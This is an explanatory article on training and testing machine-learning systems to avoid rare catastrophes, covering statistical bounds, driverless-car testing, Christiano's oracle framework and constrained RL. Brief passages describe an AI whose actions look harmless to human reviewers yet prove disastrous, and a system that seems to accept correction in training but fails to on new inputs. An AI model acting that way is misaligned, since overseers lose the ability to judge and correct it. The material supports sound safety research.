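# Learning to avoid rare catastrophes when training data almost never contains one

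## What it means to avoid a rare catastrophe

Learning to avoid rare catastrophes is a problem in machine learning, which fits a program's behaviour to data instead of writing it out by hand. Training adjusts the program until it does well on average over many examples. One terrible failure in a million examples hardly changes that average, so a system can score very well in training and still, very rarely, cause a disaster that never appeared in testing. Engineers faced a version of this problem long before machine learning. As Liu and Feng (2022) recount in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, engineers have for decades estimated the chances of rare breakdowns in queueing systems and highly dependable computers. A learning system should also get better at avoiding such events, even though its data almost never contain one.

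### Policies, episodes and the failure probability

A *policy* is the rule a system uses to choose its actions. In current systems the rule is usually a neural network, a very long formula with adjustable numbers. A driverless car's policy, for example, takes in camera images and produces steering and braking commands. An *episode* is one complete run of the system, such as a trip across town or a conversation with a chatbot. Much of the work on rare catastrophes is in reinforcement learning, where a system improves by trial and error. Each episode yields a *reward*, a number that measures how well the run went, and training changes the policy to increase the average reward.

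A *catastrophe* is an outcome so bad that it should not happen even once. Researchers count it as a yes-or-no event but draw the line in very different places. Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), gave the example in 2016 of a car that speeds up to 65 miles per hour in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* reserves the word for behaviour that must never occur in the real world, such as destroying all life on Earth, and classes a car hitting a pedestrian as merely undesirable. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) used a much milder standard in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, counting a catastrophic failure whenever a simulated humanoid robot fell over. The arithmetic is the same in each case, but how small the chance must be before anyone should use the system differs.

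Stating that chance exactly takes one more term. Some situations come up daily and others once in a decade, and the *nominal distribution* records how often each one occurs in use, or how often testers assume it does. Somebody has to supply it. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, name expert knowledge and recorded data as the two sources. The *failure probability*, written p, is then the chance that one episode ends in catastrophe when its situation comes from the nominal distribution. In the notation of Uesato and colleagues, X is the starting situation, Z stands for all the other luck in the episode, and c(X, Z) equals 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, so that

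p = E[c(X, Z)],

where E means the average over both kinds of chance. An average of zeros and ones is simply the share of ones.

A value of p means little without a definition of an episode. Liu and Feng estimate that average American drivers crash about 1.9 times per million miles, so if an episode is a ten-mile trip, p is roughly 1 in 53,000. How low p should be depends on how much harm a failure does. Uesato and colleagues imagine a car company for which a single at-fault accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million faultless miles, so a car with a p above 1 in 100 million per mile would be worse than no car. It also depends on the number of episodes. Angell, Singhal and colleagues note in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that language models answer billions of queries a day. At a billion queries a day, a one-in-a-billion failure happens about once daily.

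### Learning with catastrophes

Standard learning methods can guarantee good average behaviour on data that resemble the training data, but without strong statistical assumptions they cannot guarantee that an event missing from the training data will never happen. Christiano's 2016 formulation, "learning with catastrophes", needs only weaker assumptions because it gives the learner an extra resource.

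The resource is an *oracle*, a judge who reads the transcript of an episode (everything the system observed and did) and decides whether the behaviour in it was catastrophic. In the simplest case the judge is a person doing quality control. The oracle can also judge made-up transcripts, so the learner can find out what would be disastrous without a disaster happening, and training can begin before the system acts in the world. Once the system is in use, though, it can't consult the oracle before acting, because a car about to brake, for example, has no time to send its plan to a reviewer.

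Two numbers measure success: the probability of a catastrophe and the total reward if none occurs. The reward matters because a car that never leaves the garage avoids catastrophe but is useless. Christiano's benchmark is the best policy, within some given class, that never makes a catastrophic decision. Suppose one policy earns an average reward of 0.95 but very occasionally kills someone, while the best policy that never does earns 0.90. The learner has to match 0.90 and is not penalized for missing the other 0.05.

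The benchmark only makes sense if some policies avoid catastrophe whatever the environment does, and Christiano assumes that such policies exist. This assumption would fail if the oracle judged by outcomes alone, because an unrestricted environment could cause a catastrophe regardless of what the system did, such as by dropping a tree on the car. Christiano's oracle therefore labels a transcript catastrophic only if the system made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were plausible enough that we could expect the system to cope with them. This narrows the goal to avoiding catastrophes for which the system is responsible, and the oracle must decide which ones those are.

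The judge is a serious weak point for a highly capable system, because an action can look harmless to a human reviewer and still be disastrous. Christiano proposed using a team of people and AI systems that together are more competent than the system in training. According to the Alignment Research Center, such a "catastrophe detector" would need a reasonable chance of catching every catastrophe, and few enough false alarms that a system could be useful while almost never setting it off. The center's researchers write that they do not know how to build one.

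Special effort to avoid catastrophes may be necessary even when a system seems to accept human correction. A system that reliably accepted correction would presumably know enough to avoid disasters anyway, but the evidence that a system accepts correction comes from ordinary training and test episodes. It can do well in those episodes and still fail to accept correction on new inputs, or rarely on familiar ones.

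Christiano described two versions of the problem. In the online version, the system learns while it works, and it fails at the first real-world catastrophe. In the batch version, the system first goes through training episodes in which catastrophes carry no penalty, and only its behaviour afterwards counts. The batch version suits a car that engineers train in a simulator, where a crash wastes only computing time.

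With unlimited questions to the oracle, one could in theory solve the problem by running the learner in every possible environment, adding each catastrophic transcript to the training data with a reward of −1, and repeating until no catastrophes remain. This is impossible in practice because the number of possible environments grows exponentially. Christiano instead suggested using a second learner, a "red team", to search for environments that lead to catastrophe.

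### Finding failures, counting them and making them rarer

The distinction between finding a failure and estimating the probability of failure matters as soon as the search is incomplete. Uesato and colleagues call the first task *failure search*, and engineers who test aircraft and cars call it falsification. It requires only one counterexample, whether that situation would occur on the road every week or once in a thousand years. The second task, *risk estimation*, is to estimate p, which depends on how often failures would occur. Corso and colleagues also list an intermediate task, finding the single most likely failure under the nominal distribution.

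The error in a risk estimate should be judged relative to the size of the risk. If the true probability of catastrophe is 1 in 100,000, an estimate of zero is off by only 0.00001, yet it is useless. Uesato and colleagues therefore ask for an estimate that is, with high probability, within a chosen factor of the true value. With a factor of two, any estimate between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 50,000 would be accurate enough.

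Making failures rarer requires changing the policy, and neither finding failures nor estimating their probability does that by itself. The usual way to connect finding failures to changing the policy is *adversarial training*, which means searching for situations in which a system fails and then training it on them. How much this lowers p depends on which failures the search finds. Systems tend to have several *failure modes*, distinct ways of failing that occur in different situations. A car might misjudge white lorries against a bright sky and also brake too late on wet leaves. Suppose the lorries account for nine tenths of p and the leaves for one tenth. If a search finds a hundred crashes, all of them on leaves, training on them lowers p by a tenth at best. An accurate estimate of p can give a company reason to keep the car off the road, but it doesn't show the engineers what to repair.

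### Where the rarity comes from

Failures can be rare for different reasons, and a bare value of p does not distinguish them. If crashes happen only in some dangerous kind of situation, then

p = (chance that the situation arises) × (chance of failure once it has).

Two different cars could both have a p of 1 in 100,000. The first meets a child running out from behind a bus once in 100,000 trips and hits the child every time. The second passes a certain junction on every tenth trip and fails there once in 10,000 passes. The first car's policy is bad at a rare situation, so testers who can stage that situation will see the failure at once, but they have to know what to stage. For the second car, staging the junction makes failures only ten times more frequent, because the policy nearly always handles the junction. Failure there depends on something else, perhaps an unlucky combination of glare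 and speed, which testers have to discover. Much of the problem in driving safety is of the first kind. Liu and Feng trace what they call the "curse of rarity" to critical events that hardly ever occur in ordinary traffic.

A failure can also be rare in training but common in use, either because the nominal distribution has changed or because the developers had it wrong from the start. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a cleaning robot trained on factory floors that does a lot of harm when it uses the same harsh chemicals in an office, or that tries to wash an office pet with soap because it has never encountered one. Such a system often makes its mistakes with high confidence. Suppose a policy always fails in a situation that arises in one training episode in a million but in one episode in a thousand after release. Even a perfect estimate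 of how often this failure occurs in training would be too low by a factor of a thousand after release. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) says the main reason to study very small probabilities in language models is that a change in the inputs can greatly increase them.

### Neighbouring problems

The catastrophe problem most closely resembles *class imbalance*, in which a program that sorts cases into classes has far fewer examples of one class than of the others. *A Comprehensive Survey on Imbalanced Data Learning* (Gao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) lists fraudulent payments, rare diseases and product defects as examples. On one set of mammography data, a program that always gave the majority answer was right 97.68% of the time, slightly more often than a trained decision tree, according to *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026). But the remedies for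 class imbalance don't carry over easily. SMOTE, the standard method for creating extra rare examples, places a new point at random on the line between a real rare example and another one near it. This requires at least two real examples, and a developer whose system has never crashed has none. Catastrophes can also be much rarer than the classes usually studied. Liu and Feng observe that most imbalance research on images deals with ratios below 1,000 to 1. And because whether an episode ends in a crash depends on the policy, each round of training changes which episodes belong to the rare class, whereas training a program to read scans doesn't change which patients have tumours.

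*Safe exploration* means not failing while learning. In Amodei and colleagues' example, a cleaning robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but not by pushing a wet mop into an electrical outlet. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) requires its safety condition to hold in every learning episode. Whenever the condition is at risk, the system switches to a cautious policy prepared in advance. The condition limits the average accumulated cost, so unless that limit is zero, it can still allow an occasional disaster. Christiano's online version also requires avoiding failure during learning, but in the batch version a thousand simulated crashes are acceptable, even welcome, if the finished policy does not crash.

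Research on *adversarial examples* studies whether a tiny change to an input can fool a system. In the classic test, an attacker tries to make an image classifier give the wrong answer by changing each pixel by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255, too little for most people to notice. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes resistance to such attacks as necessary for robustness but not sufficient, and as still largely unsolved. The test covers only images very close to known ones and ignores how often they would occur. Rare catastrophes mostly involve inputs outside that range. For example, a street under fresh snow differs from the same street in summer in nearly every pixel. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) makes the general point that small bounded perturbations cannot represent this kind of natural variation, which also causes errors.

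### A running example

A deliberately simple car will serve for calculations. Each episode is one trip, and each trip has a hazard score X, a single number for how demanding the conditions are. The scores follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that about two thirds of trips score between −1 and 1. The car crashes whenever the score exceeds 4.26 and never otherwise. Its failure probability is therefore

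p = P(X > 4.26) ≈ 0.00001,

or about 1 in 100,000. Real systems fail at such rates. The simulated humanoid of Uesato and colleagues fell about once in 110,000 episodes, after a training run of 300,000.

The bell curve is the nominal distribution, and it describes the roads. The threshold of 4.26 is a property of the policy, and a better policy would have a higher one. The car has one failure mode, and its failures are rare only because dangerous trips are rare. Real situations take thousands of numbers to describe, and the tester isn't given a threshold. But anyone can check an estimation method against this example, because its answer is known.

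## How little a record without failures proves

The car in the running example crashes about once in 100,000 trips. If testers run it for 100,000 trips in a simulator, the chance of seeing no crash is (1 − 0.00001)^100,000, or about 37%. A record without crashes can't show that the crash probability p is zero, but it does make large values of p implausible.

### The rule of three

If episodes are independent and each ends in catastrophe with probability p, the chance of n clean episodes in a row is (1 − p)^n. The usual convention is to reject any value of p that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. The largest value that survives satisfies

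(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n episodes without a failure, the 95% upper bound on p is about 3/n. To show with 95% confidence that p is at most 1 in 100,000, the car's testers need about 300,000 trips without a failure.

The test can also fail cars that are much safer than required. A car whose p is exactly 1 in 100,000 completes 300,000 trips without a crash only 5% of the time, as intended. But a car ten times safer crashes at least once in about a quarter of such tests.

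Running enough tests is already difficult with simulated robots. Uesato and colleagues tested five humanoid agents from random starting positions and needed, on average, between 60,000 and 180,000 episodes to see one fall, depending on the agent. The middle agent fell about once every 110,000 episodes. By the rule of three, a 95% chance of seeing it fall at least once would require about 330,000 episodes, more than its training took.

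### Measuring p by counting failures

A company may want an estimate of p instead of an upper bound. The plain method is to run n episodes and take the share that fail. Each episode contributes a 0 or a 1 with variance p(1 − p), so the share has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing by p gives the relative error:

√((1 − p)/(np)) ≈ 1/√(np).

Since np is the expected number of failures, the accuracy depends almost entirely on how many failures the testers see. Getting the error down to 10% takes about 100 failures. For the car in the running example, that means 10 million trips, or 19 years of computing if one machine simulates a trip per minute. If the engineers make the car ten times safer, the same accuracy takes ten times as many trips.

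A small experiment in *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) gives a rough check on the formula. An agent had to cross a grid containing a patch of lava, and it failed about 4 times in 1,000. Plain sampling took about 19,300 episodes to reach a stable estimate, and the estimates for three versions of the task had standard deviations of 9.5% to 12.5%. The formula gives 11%, assuming each estimate used all of those episodes.

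### How many miles a driverless car would need

The best-known application of this arithmetic is to road testing. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, uses as its benchmark the 2013 death rate on American roads, 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by the death rate per mile). A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

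Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers takes much longer. If their true death rate were 20% below the human one, the fleet would need to drive about 5 billion miles to have an even chance of demonstrating the difference. Raising that chance to 80% would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same hundred cars. For a 5% improvement, the figure is 215 billion miles.

The calculation treats each mile as an independent trial with the same chance of a death, so it holds only if the car stays the same throughout the test and the test miles resemble the miles driven in use. Kalra and Paddock also treat the human rate as exactly known, although it fell from 1.73 to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013. They point out that allowing for this uncertainty would increase the number of test miles required.

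*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND's model, like those of the companies Mobileye and Volvo, relies on the bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection doesn't apply to the 275 million miles, which come from the exact formula for a clean record. It also has little effect on the 5 billion, because a fleet driving that far would have about 43 deaths on average, and the bell curve is a reasonable approximation above 30 or so.

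### Will the next n episodes be clean too?

A passenger might care less about a bound on p than about the chance that the car will keep going without a crash. A tester can calculate that chance directly with Bayesian statistics, because it treats p as uncertain. The tester starts with a *prior*, a distribution of belief over the possible values of p, and updates it on the test results.

Take a uniform prior, which gives every value of p between 0 and 1 equal weight. Averaged over that prior, the chance of n clean episodes is 1/(n + 1), and the chance of n + m clean episodes is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second expression by the first gives the chance that the next m episodes are clean, once n already have been:

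(n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

After n clean trips, the chance that the next n are also clean is almost exactly one half. For example, after 300,000 clean trips, the chance of another 300,000 is about 50%. For a 99% chance that the next million trips are clean, the tester needs about 99 million clean trips first.

This is consistent with the rule of three, which says that under the same prior there is a 95% probability that p is below 3/n. But p could be 1/n, well within that bound, and then the chance of no failures in the next n episodes would be only 37%.

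*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) derives the one-half result for software running continuously. It considers requirements such as the one for civil aircraft, which allows fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. Across 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, that requirement still leaves roughly a 10% chance of at least one such failure. But a tester without prior beliefs would need a billion failure-free hours to conclude that the software had an even chance of running for another billion without failing.

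A stronger prior helps only if the observer was already almost as confident before the test as they want to be after it. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, and the observer wants to conclude that it has a 50% chance of running for a million more. With one of the weaker priors that allow this, the observer must have given the program a 46% chance of lasting a million hours before the test began, so the 1,000 hours raised that estimate by four percentage points.

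In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to observe one failure in a system with a failure probability of one in a billion per ten-hour flight. Such a system fails on average once in 10 billion hours, so the average wait would be over a million years with one test unit and 114 years with 10,000.

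Littlewood and Strigini also asked whether engineers could establish high reliability sooner by repairing each bug and extrapolating the improvement. For one experimental program, the trend implied that the engineers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. They explain that progress slows because the bugs that cause frequent failures show up early, leaving the ones that rarely cause failures. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

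### The premises of the argument

The argument that testing alone cannot certify very low failure rates depends on four assumptions: the required failure probability p is far smaller than one over the number of episodes anyone can feasibly run, the system and its surroundings stay the same, episodes are independent, and the tester knows only how many episodes ended in failure.

Whether testing can establish the required p depends on the harm in question. Kalra and Paddock's method requires only 1.6 million miles without a reported crash to show that a car matches the human rate of reported crashes, and Waymo had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles by the time of *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020). Butler and Finelli also allow an exception for a system that acts rarely but that engineers can test quickly. If it handles one input a day and each test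 takes a tenth of a second, their million years of testing fall to 16 months. They thought this of little use for flight control, which handles ten or more inputs a second. Car makers can similarly test faster in simulation, but the resulting estimate of p applies to the simulated roads, and someone has to show that real roads resemble them.

Developers keep retraining most learned policies, so the assumption that the system stays unchanged is false for them. Retraining usually weakens the evidence from earlier operation, because an update meant to repair one fault can introduce a worse one, and only more operation without failures would show that it hadn't. Discarding all earlier miles after every update would be wasteful, though, so recent work looks for justified ways to reuse some of that evidence. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers a car that moves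 to conditions with fewer adverse scenarios. After 200 clean scenarios in the new conditions, the assessor's confidence is 84%. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old conditions raises it to about 90%, where it levels off because of doubt about how far the old record applies to the new conditions.

Dependence between episodes can weaken the evidence even more. Suppose trips come in batches of ten on the same road in the same weather, and either all ten crash or none does. Then 300,000 trips without a crash amount to only 30,000 independent trials, and the upper bound on p rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. Real dependence is less extreme, but miles driven in the same sunny suburb every day still provide less evidence than the same number of independent miles.

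The fourth premise, that the tester has only a count of failures, offers the most room for escape.

### Admitting prior evidence

Engineers usually know something about a car before it reaches the road, from sources such as simulation or checks of its emergency braking. It is hard to turn this knowledge into a prior that assumes no more than they know. When the test data contain few or no failures, the shape of the prior largely determines the conclusion about the car's safety.

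In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor states only part of a prior belief, and the analysis uses the least favourable prior that fits it. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) extended the method to driverless cars in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*. Before any road testing, their assessor has confidence θ that the probability of failure per mile, p, is no higher than an engineering goal g. The assessor then wants to establish that p is no higher than some looser bound b.

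With a clean record, the worst case puts all the belief on two values. A car that only just meets the goal is the good car least likely to produce the record, and a car only just worse than b is the bad car most likely to produce it. After n clean miles, the confidence in the claim is therefore at least

θ(1 − g)^n / [θ(1 − g)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n].

Zhao and colleagues set b at the death rate for human drivers and g a hundred times lower. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the car's rate is no higher than g needs 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of RAND's figure, to become 95% confident that it is no higher than b. An assessor who starts at 10% needs 476 million. For the car in the running example, with the same ratio of g to b, an assessor who starts at 90% needs about 75,000 trips without a failure to become 95% confident that p is at most 1 in 100,000. One who starts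 at 10% needs about 520,000.

This approach does reduce the miles needed, but the 69 million miles only raised confidence from 90% to 95%. The result depends on the original 90%, and Zhao and colleagues say that justifying beliefs strong enough for the safety levels people want from driverless cars is an unsolved problem. No number of failure-free miles can justify a claim stricter than g, because the assessor stated no belief about anything below g.

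Failures also greatly increase the mileage this method requires. With one death on the record, the confident assessor needs 3.9 billion miles to support a bound of 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles, compared with 243 million miles under the classical calculation.

An assessor's confidence after a failure can depend on how much detail engineers recorded about it. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a safety monitor that can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. If the log shows only that one failure occurred, a conservative assessor can regain confidence after enough further successes, but if it also shows which kind occurred, the assessor's confidence can fall to zero and never recover. This is because the worst-case prior allows that a good monitor almost never fails in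 that way, so a single such failure almost proves the monitor is bad. The assessor is therefore more optimistic with the less detailed log, despite treating both logs conservatively. Setting a small minimum probability for each kind of failure makes recovery possible again, but the assessor then has to justify those minimums.

### Counting near misses

Near misses are far more common than crashes, so it is tempting to count them instead. If every crash begins as a near miss, then

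p = (chance of a near miss) × (chance that a near miss becomes a crash).

Suppose the car's testers see 300 near misses and no crashes in 300,000 trips. They can estimate the rate of near misses well, at 1 in 1,000 trips. Since none of the 300 near misses became a crash, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 in 100 on the chance that one does. Multiplying the two gives 1 in 100,000, the same bound they had before counting near misses. Near misses tighten the bound only if the testers know from another source, perhaps physics or human crash records, how often one turns into a crash.

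A safety record has to count the right events. Zhao and colleagues studied disengagements, when a test car hands control to its human driver. From the 528 that Waymo reported over 51 months, they forecast a median of 7,000 to 8,000 miles until the next one. But they warn that a falling rate doesn't necessarily mean the car is getting safer. As a car improves, its driver may trust it more and intervene less often when needed, and a company judged on disengagements has a reason to reduce them without making the car safer.

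Some failures come with no near misses. Engineers can measure the stress a heavy lorry puts on a bridge and extrapolate to heavier loads. Littlewood and Strigini argue that software usually has no such scale of stress, because a specific combination of inputs triggers the failure. Similarly, the car in the running example drives perfectly at a hazard score of 4.25 and crashes at 4.27.

### Building a safety case

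A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It can combine tests with proofs, design rules and facts about how the parts fit together. But modest pieces of evidence don't necessarily add up to a strong conclusion. Littlewood and Strigini considered a product with a good development process and a long test without failures, and found that the two together justified only somewhat more confidence than either alone.

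A system's architecture can support a stronger safety claim than a record without failures can. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes a design whose risk can be calculated with a simple formula. In the two-channel version, a complex main channel does the work and a much simpler one stands by to keep the system safe. If the main channel fails on 1 demand in 10,000, and the simple channel has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing any fault, then the probability that both fail on a demand is at most 1 in 10 million. Testers can check the first number with tens of thousands of runs, and engineers can support the second by proof and inspection, which are feasible only because that channel is simple.

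The probabilities can be multiplied only if the events are independent. Failures of two complex programs aren't independent, even when separate teams write them, because both programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. The two-channel argument avoids this problem because it is based on whether the simple channel is faultless, which doesn't depend on the current input. The assessor's doubts about the two channels may still be linked, for instance if both rely on the same mistaken description of the road.

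For a car, the simple channel might be a conventional program that brings the vehicle to a safe stop. Zhao and colleagues see such subsystems as the best source of strong prior confidence. The simple channel works only where a simple program can recognise the danger and has a safe action available. Stopping is usually safe in a quiet street but may not be on a motorway.

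## Why learning stalls when failures are rare

Testing a self-driving car only requires estimating how often it crashes. Training it also requires working out which change to its policy would have prevented a crash, and collecting new evidence every time the policy changes.

### From a batch of episodes to an update

In *policy gradient* methods, a large family within reinforcement learning, the policy gives every available action a probability, and training shifts those probabilities. Training first runs the current policy for a batch of n episodes. For each episode it then calculates a direction, meaning the small change in the network's adjustable numbers that would most increase the probability of the actions the policy chose. It multiplies each direction by the episode's total reward R, so that actions in well-rewarded episodes gain more probability, and averages the results:

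estimated gradient = (1/n) × Σ Rᵢ × (direction for episode i).

Finally, it moves the network's numbers a small step along this average and collects a new batch.

Suppose the car in the running example earns 1 for an ordinary trip and loses 100,000 for a crash. It crashes once in 100,000 trips, so it loses an average of 1 per trip to crashes, about as much as it earns. But only about 1% of 1,000-trip batches contain a crash. In the other 99%, the update would be the same whether the penalty was 10 or 10 million. In a batch with one crash, the penalty adds 100,000/1,000 = 100 to the average loss per trip, a hundred times the true average. Crashes affect the gradient estimate in the same way, because the penalty multiplies the direction for the crashed trip.

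The estimate is right on average, since 1% of 100 is 1, but nearly every update is far off. The relative error, 1/√(np), is 10, so the noise is ten times as large as the signal. Measuring p to within 10% would take 10 million trips. A single update of the same accuracy would take as many, and training usually takes thousands of updates.

A larger penalty doesn't help, because it multiplies the signal and the noise by the same factor. It also makes the average reward harder to estimate. Uesato and colleagues calculate that the number of episodes needed to guarantee a fixed error grows with the square of the largest penalty. For their imagined company, where one accident outweighs 100 million miles of good driving, that means 10^16 times as many trips. Engineers often cap the size of an update to keep the policy from changing too much at once, but a cap also reduces how much the policy learns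 from a crash. If they limit the crash's contribution to 1 instead of 100, its average contribution falls to 0.01, a hundredth of the correct value.

Batches without a crash can also make the car less safe. If driving slightly faster earns a little more on ordinary trips, 99 updates in 100 push the car to drive faster, even if that makes crashes more likely. The batches that correct this become rarer as the car gets safer. When the crash probability is 1 in a million, only one batch in 1,000 contains a crash.

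Uesato and colleagues found results consistent with this in their simulated humanoid. They saved 50 versions at even intervals during training, after the early stage when it fell very often, and ran each for 160,000 episodes. Average reward usually rises fairly steadily during training, but the failure rate didn't fall steadily, and choosing the final version would not have given a reliable robot. Some of the unevenness may be chance, since a version that falls once in 110,000 episodes would fall only once or twice in 160,000.

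### The curse of rarity

In the 2024 *Nature Communications* version of their paper, Liu and Feng use *curse of rarity* to mean that the events of interest are so improbable, and involve so many variables, that most available data contain very little information about them. The number of variables matters because danger can arise from countless combinations of weather, road layout and behaviour.

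They support the definition with a theorem about gradients. Divide the training data into safety-critical events, which occur with probability ρ, and everything else. Then compute two estimates from the same n data points, one using all of them and the other setting the gradient of every ordinary point to zero. If the ordinary gradients average to zero, the two estimates have the same mean. If, in addition, squared gradients are on average as large in the critical data as in the data overall, then

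variance using all data ≥ 10^r × variance using critical data only, where r = −log₁₀ ρ.

Liu and Feng call r the rarity, and say that the variance could grow exponentially with it. Because r is a logarithm, making the events ten times rarer makes the factor only ten times larger. For events that occur once in 100,000 data points, the factor is 100,000.

The theorem concerns noise from ordinary trips whose gradients cancel out over the long run but not within one batch. This is a separate problem from the missing crashes in the batch calculation. Ignoring those trips removes their noise but adds no crashes, so a batch without any critical event still gives an estimate of zero. The second condition also fails when a crash carries a huge penalty, because crash gradients are then much larger than ordinary ones. Liu and Feng say that this condition fits best at the start of training, when the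 network is still close to random, and that they chose both conditions mainly to simplify the theory.

Deciding which events are critical is itself hard. In their 2022 preprint, Liu and Feng argue that crashes alone may not be enough to train a car. They say the data should also include near misses, because the gradient depends on both penalties and rewards, and near misses contain examples of actions that work. Even a recording of a crash may contain long stretches with no useful information before anything dangerous begins.

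The curse affects each part of developing a driverless car. In perception, ordinary examples can outnumber safety-critical ones by more than a million to one. Several misclassified video frames in a row can be dangerous even if a single one does no harm, and such runs are much rarer than single errors. In prediction, a small mistake about a jaywalker's path can cause a false alarm or a missed danger. In planning, the shortage of data on dangerous events makes the policy gradient noisy. Engineers can instead use formal methods, which prove a plan safe under stated assumptions, but then they have to check that the assumptions hold in every rare situation. In validation, the same shortage is why Kalra and Paddock calculated that hundreds of millions of test miles would be needed. Engineers can generate dangerous scenarios instead, but many methods for doing so can handle only short scenes with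 few moving objects.

Safe driving is still learnable when failures are rare. Liu and Feng point out that people typically learn to drive in less than a hundred hours, and suggest that models with better general reasoning might also need fewer dangerous examples.

### Forgetting a danger

A policy that has learned to avoid a danger can lose that ability through further training. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated this with deep Q-networks. A deep Q-network estimates the total future reward of each action in the current situation, and the program normally takes the action with the highest estimate. The network trains on a *replay buffer*, a store of past experiences.

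While the policy still crashes, the buffer contains crashes, and the estimates for the actions leading to them stay low. Once the policy avoids crashing, newer and safer experiences replace the old crashes. Each update changes weights that the network uses for every situation, so training on safe situations also shifts the estimates for dangerous ones, and no data remain to correct them. Eventually the policy starts taking dangerous actions again. Keeping all past experiences doesn't solve the problem, because crashes become an ever smaller share of them. A program that stored a separate estimate for every situation wouldn't have this problem, but real tasks have far too many situations for that.

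Lipton and colleagues built a game called Adventure Seeker to isolate the effect. A player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1 and moves left or right by 0.01 each turn, plus some random noise. The reward equals the position, but a player who goes past 1 falls off and dies. Always going left above a certain height solves the game. The network quickly learned a good policy, but with more training it ended up always moving right.

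Their remedy, *intrinsic fear*, adds a second network that estimates the probability of a catastrophe within the next few moves. Whenever a catastrophe occurs, the program saves the states just before it in a permanent danger buffer, and it saves the earlier states of that episode in a safe buffer. The fear network trains on equal numbers from each, however rare catastrophes have become. The program then subtracts the fear network's output F, multiplied by a constant λ, from the target for the main network:

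target = reward + best estimated future reward − λF.

On Adventure Seeker, every policy trained this way stopped dying within 14 runs. Results on Cart-Pole, where the program balances a pole on a moving cart, depended on how early the warning came. When the fear network learned to recognise only the last five moves before a fall, some runs survived for millions of steps and others failed repeatedly, because five moves left too little time to recover. Lipton and colleagues therefore extended the warning to 20 moves.

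In tests on three Atari games, with each lost life counted as a catastrophe, intrinsic fear raised the score in all three. It also reduced the number of deaths in Asteroids. In Seaquest the death rate stayed about the same, perhaps because the policy could score more points by losing lives. A theorem shows that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy enters danger states with probability at most ε, the added fear lowers average reward by at most λε.

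These experiments show that a separate memory can preserve knowledge of a danger the policy has already encountered. Filling the danger buffer still requires catastrophes, unless a human overseer blocks dangerous actions and labels them. Agents lose lives often in Atari games, so the results don't show how well a fear network would learn from only one or two crashes.

### Putting a limit on harm

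*Constrained reinforcement learning* keeps harm separate from reward. Each step can incur a cost as well as earn a reward, and the aim is to

maximise E[total reward] subject to E[total cost] ≤ d,

where d is a limit that the engineers choose. They no longer have to guess how many points of reward a collision is worth. A common approach, the *Lagrangian* method, puts a price on cost and trains the policy to maximise reward minus price times cost. The price rises while the average cost is above d and falls while it is below.

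In principle, this scheme can handle catastrophes. If an episode has a cost of 1 when it ends in catastrophe and 0 otherwise, the expected cost is p. But suppose engineers set a limit of 1 in a million for the car in the running example, which crashes ten times that often. In 99% of batches the measured cost is zero, so the penalty for crashing goes down even though the car is too dangerous. In the other batches the measured cost is usually 1 in 1,000, a thousand times the limit, so the penalty jumps.

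When costs vary in size, a limit on the average also allows an occasional disaster. With a limit of 25, a policy that incurs no cost in 99 episodes and 2,000 in the hundredth is within the limit, because its average is 20. Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, warn that such constraints can still allow violations, especially early in training or when conditions change.

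Some methods constrain the worst episodes instead of the average, such as by limiting CVaR, the average loss over the worst fraction of episodes. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, fit a curve from extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, to the costs of above-average episodes. They use the curve to estimate a cost level that very few episodes exceed, and require that level to stay below the limit. Their method also replays extreme samples more often. In their experiments, it reduced violations during training while keeping rewards competitive. However, it depends on costs that vary in size, so it can't fit the curve if every episode so far has had a cost of exactly zero.

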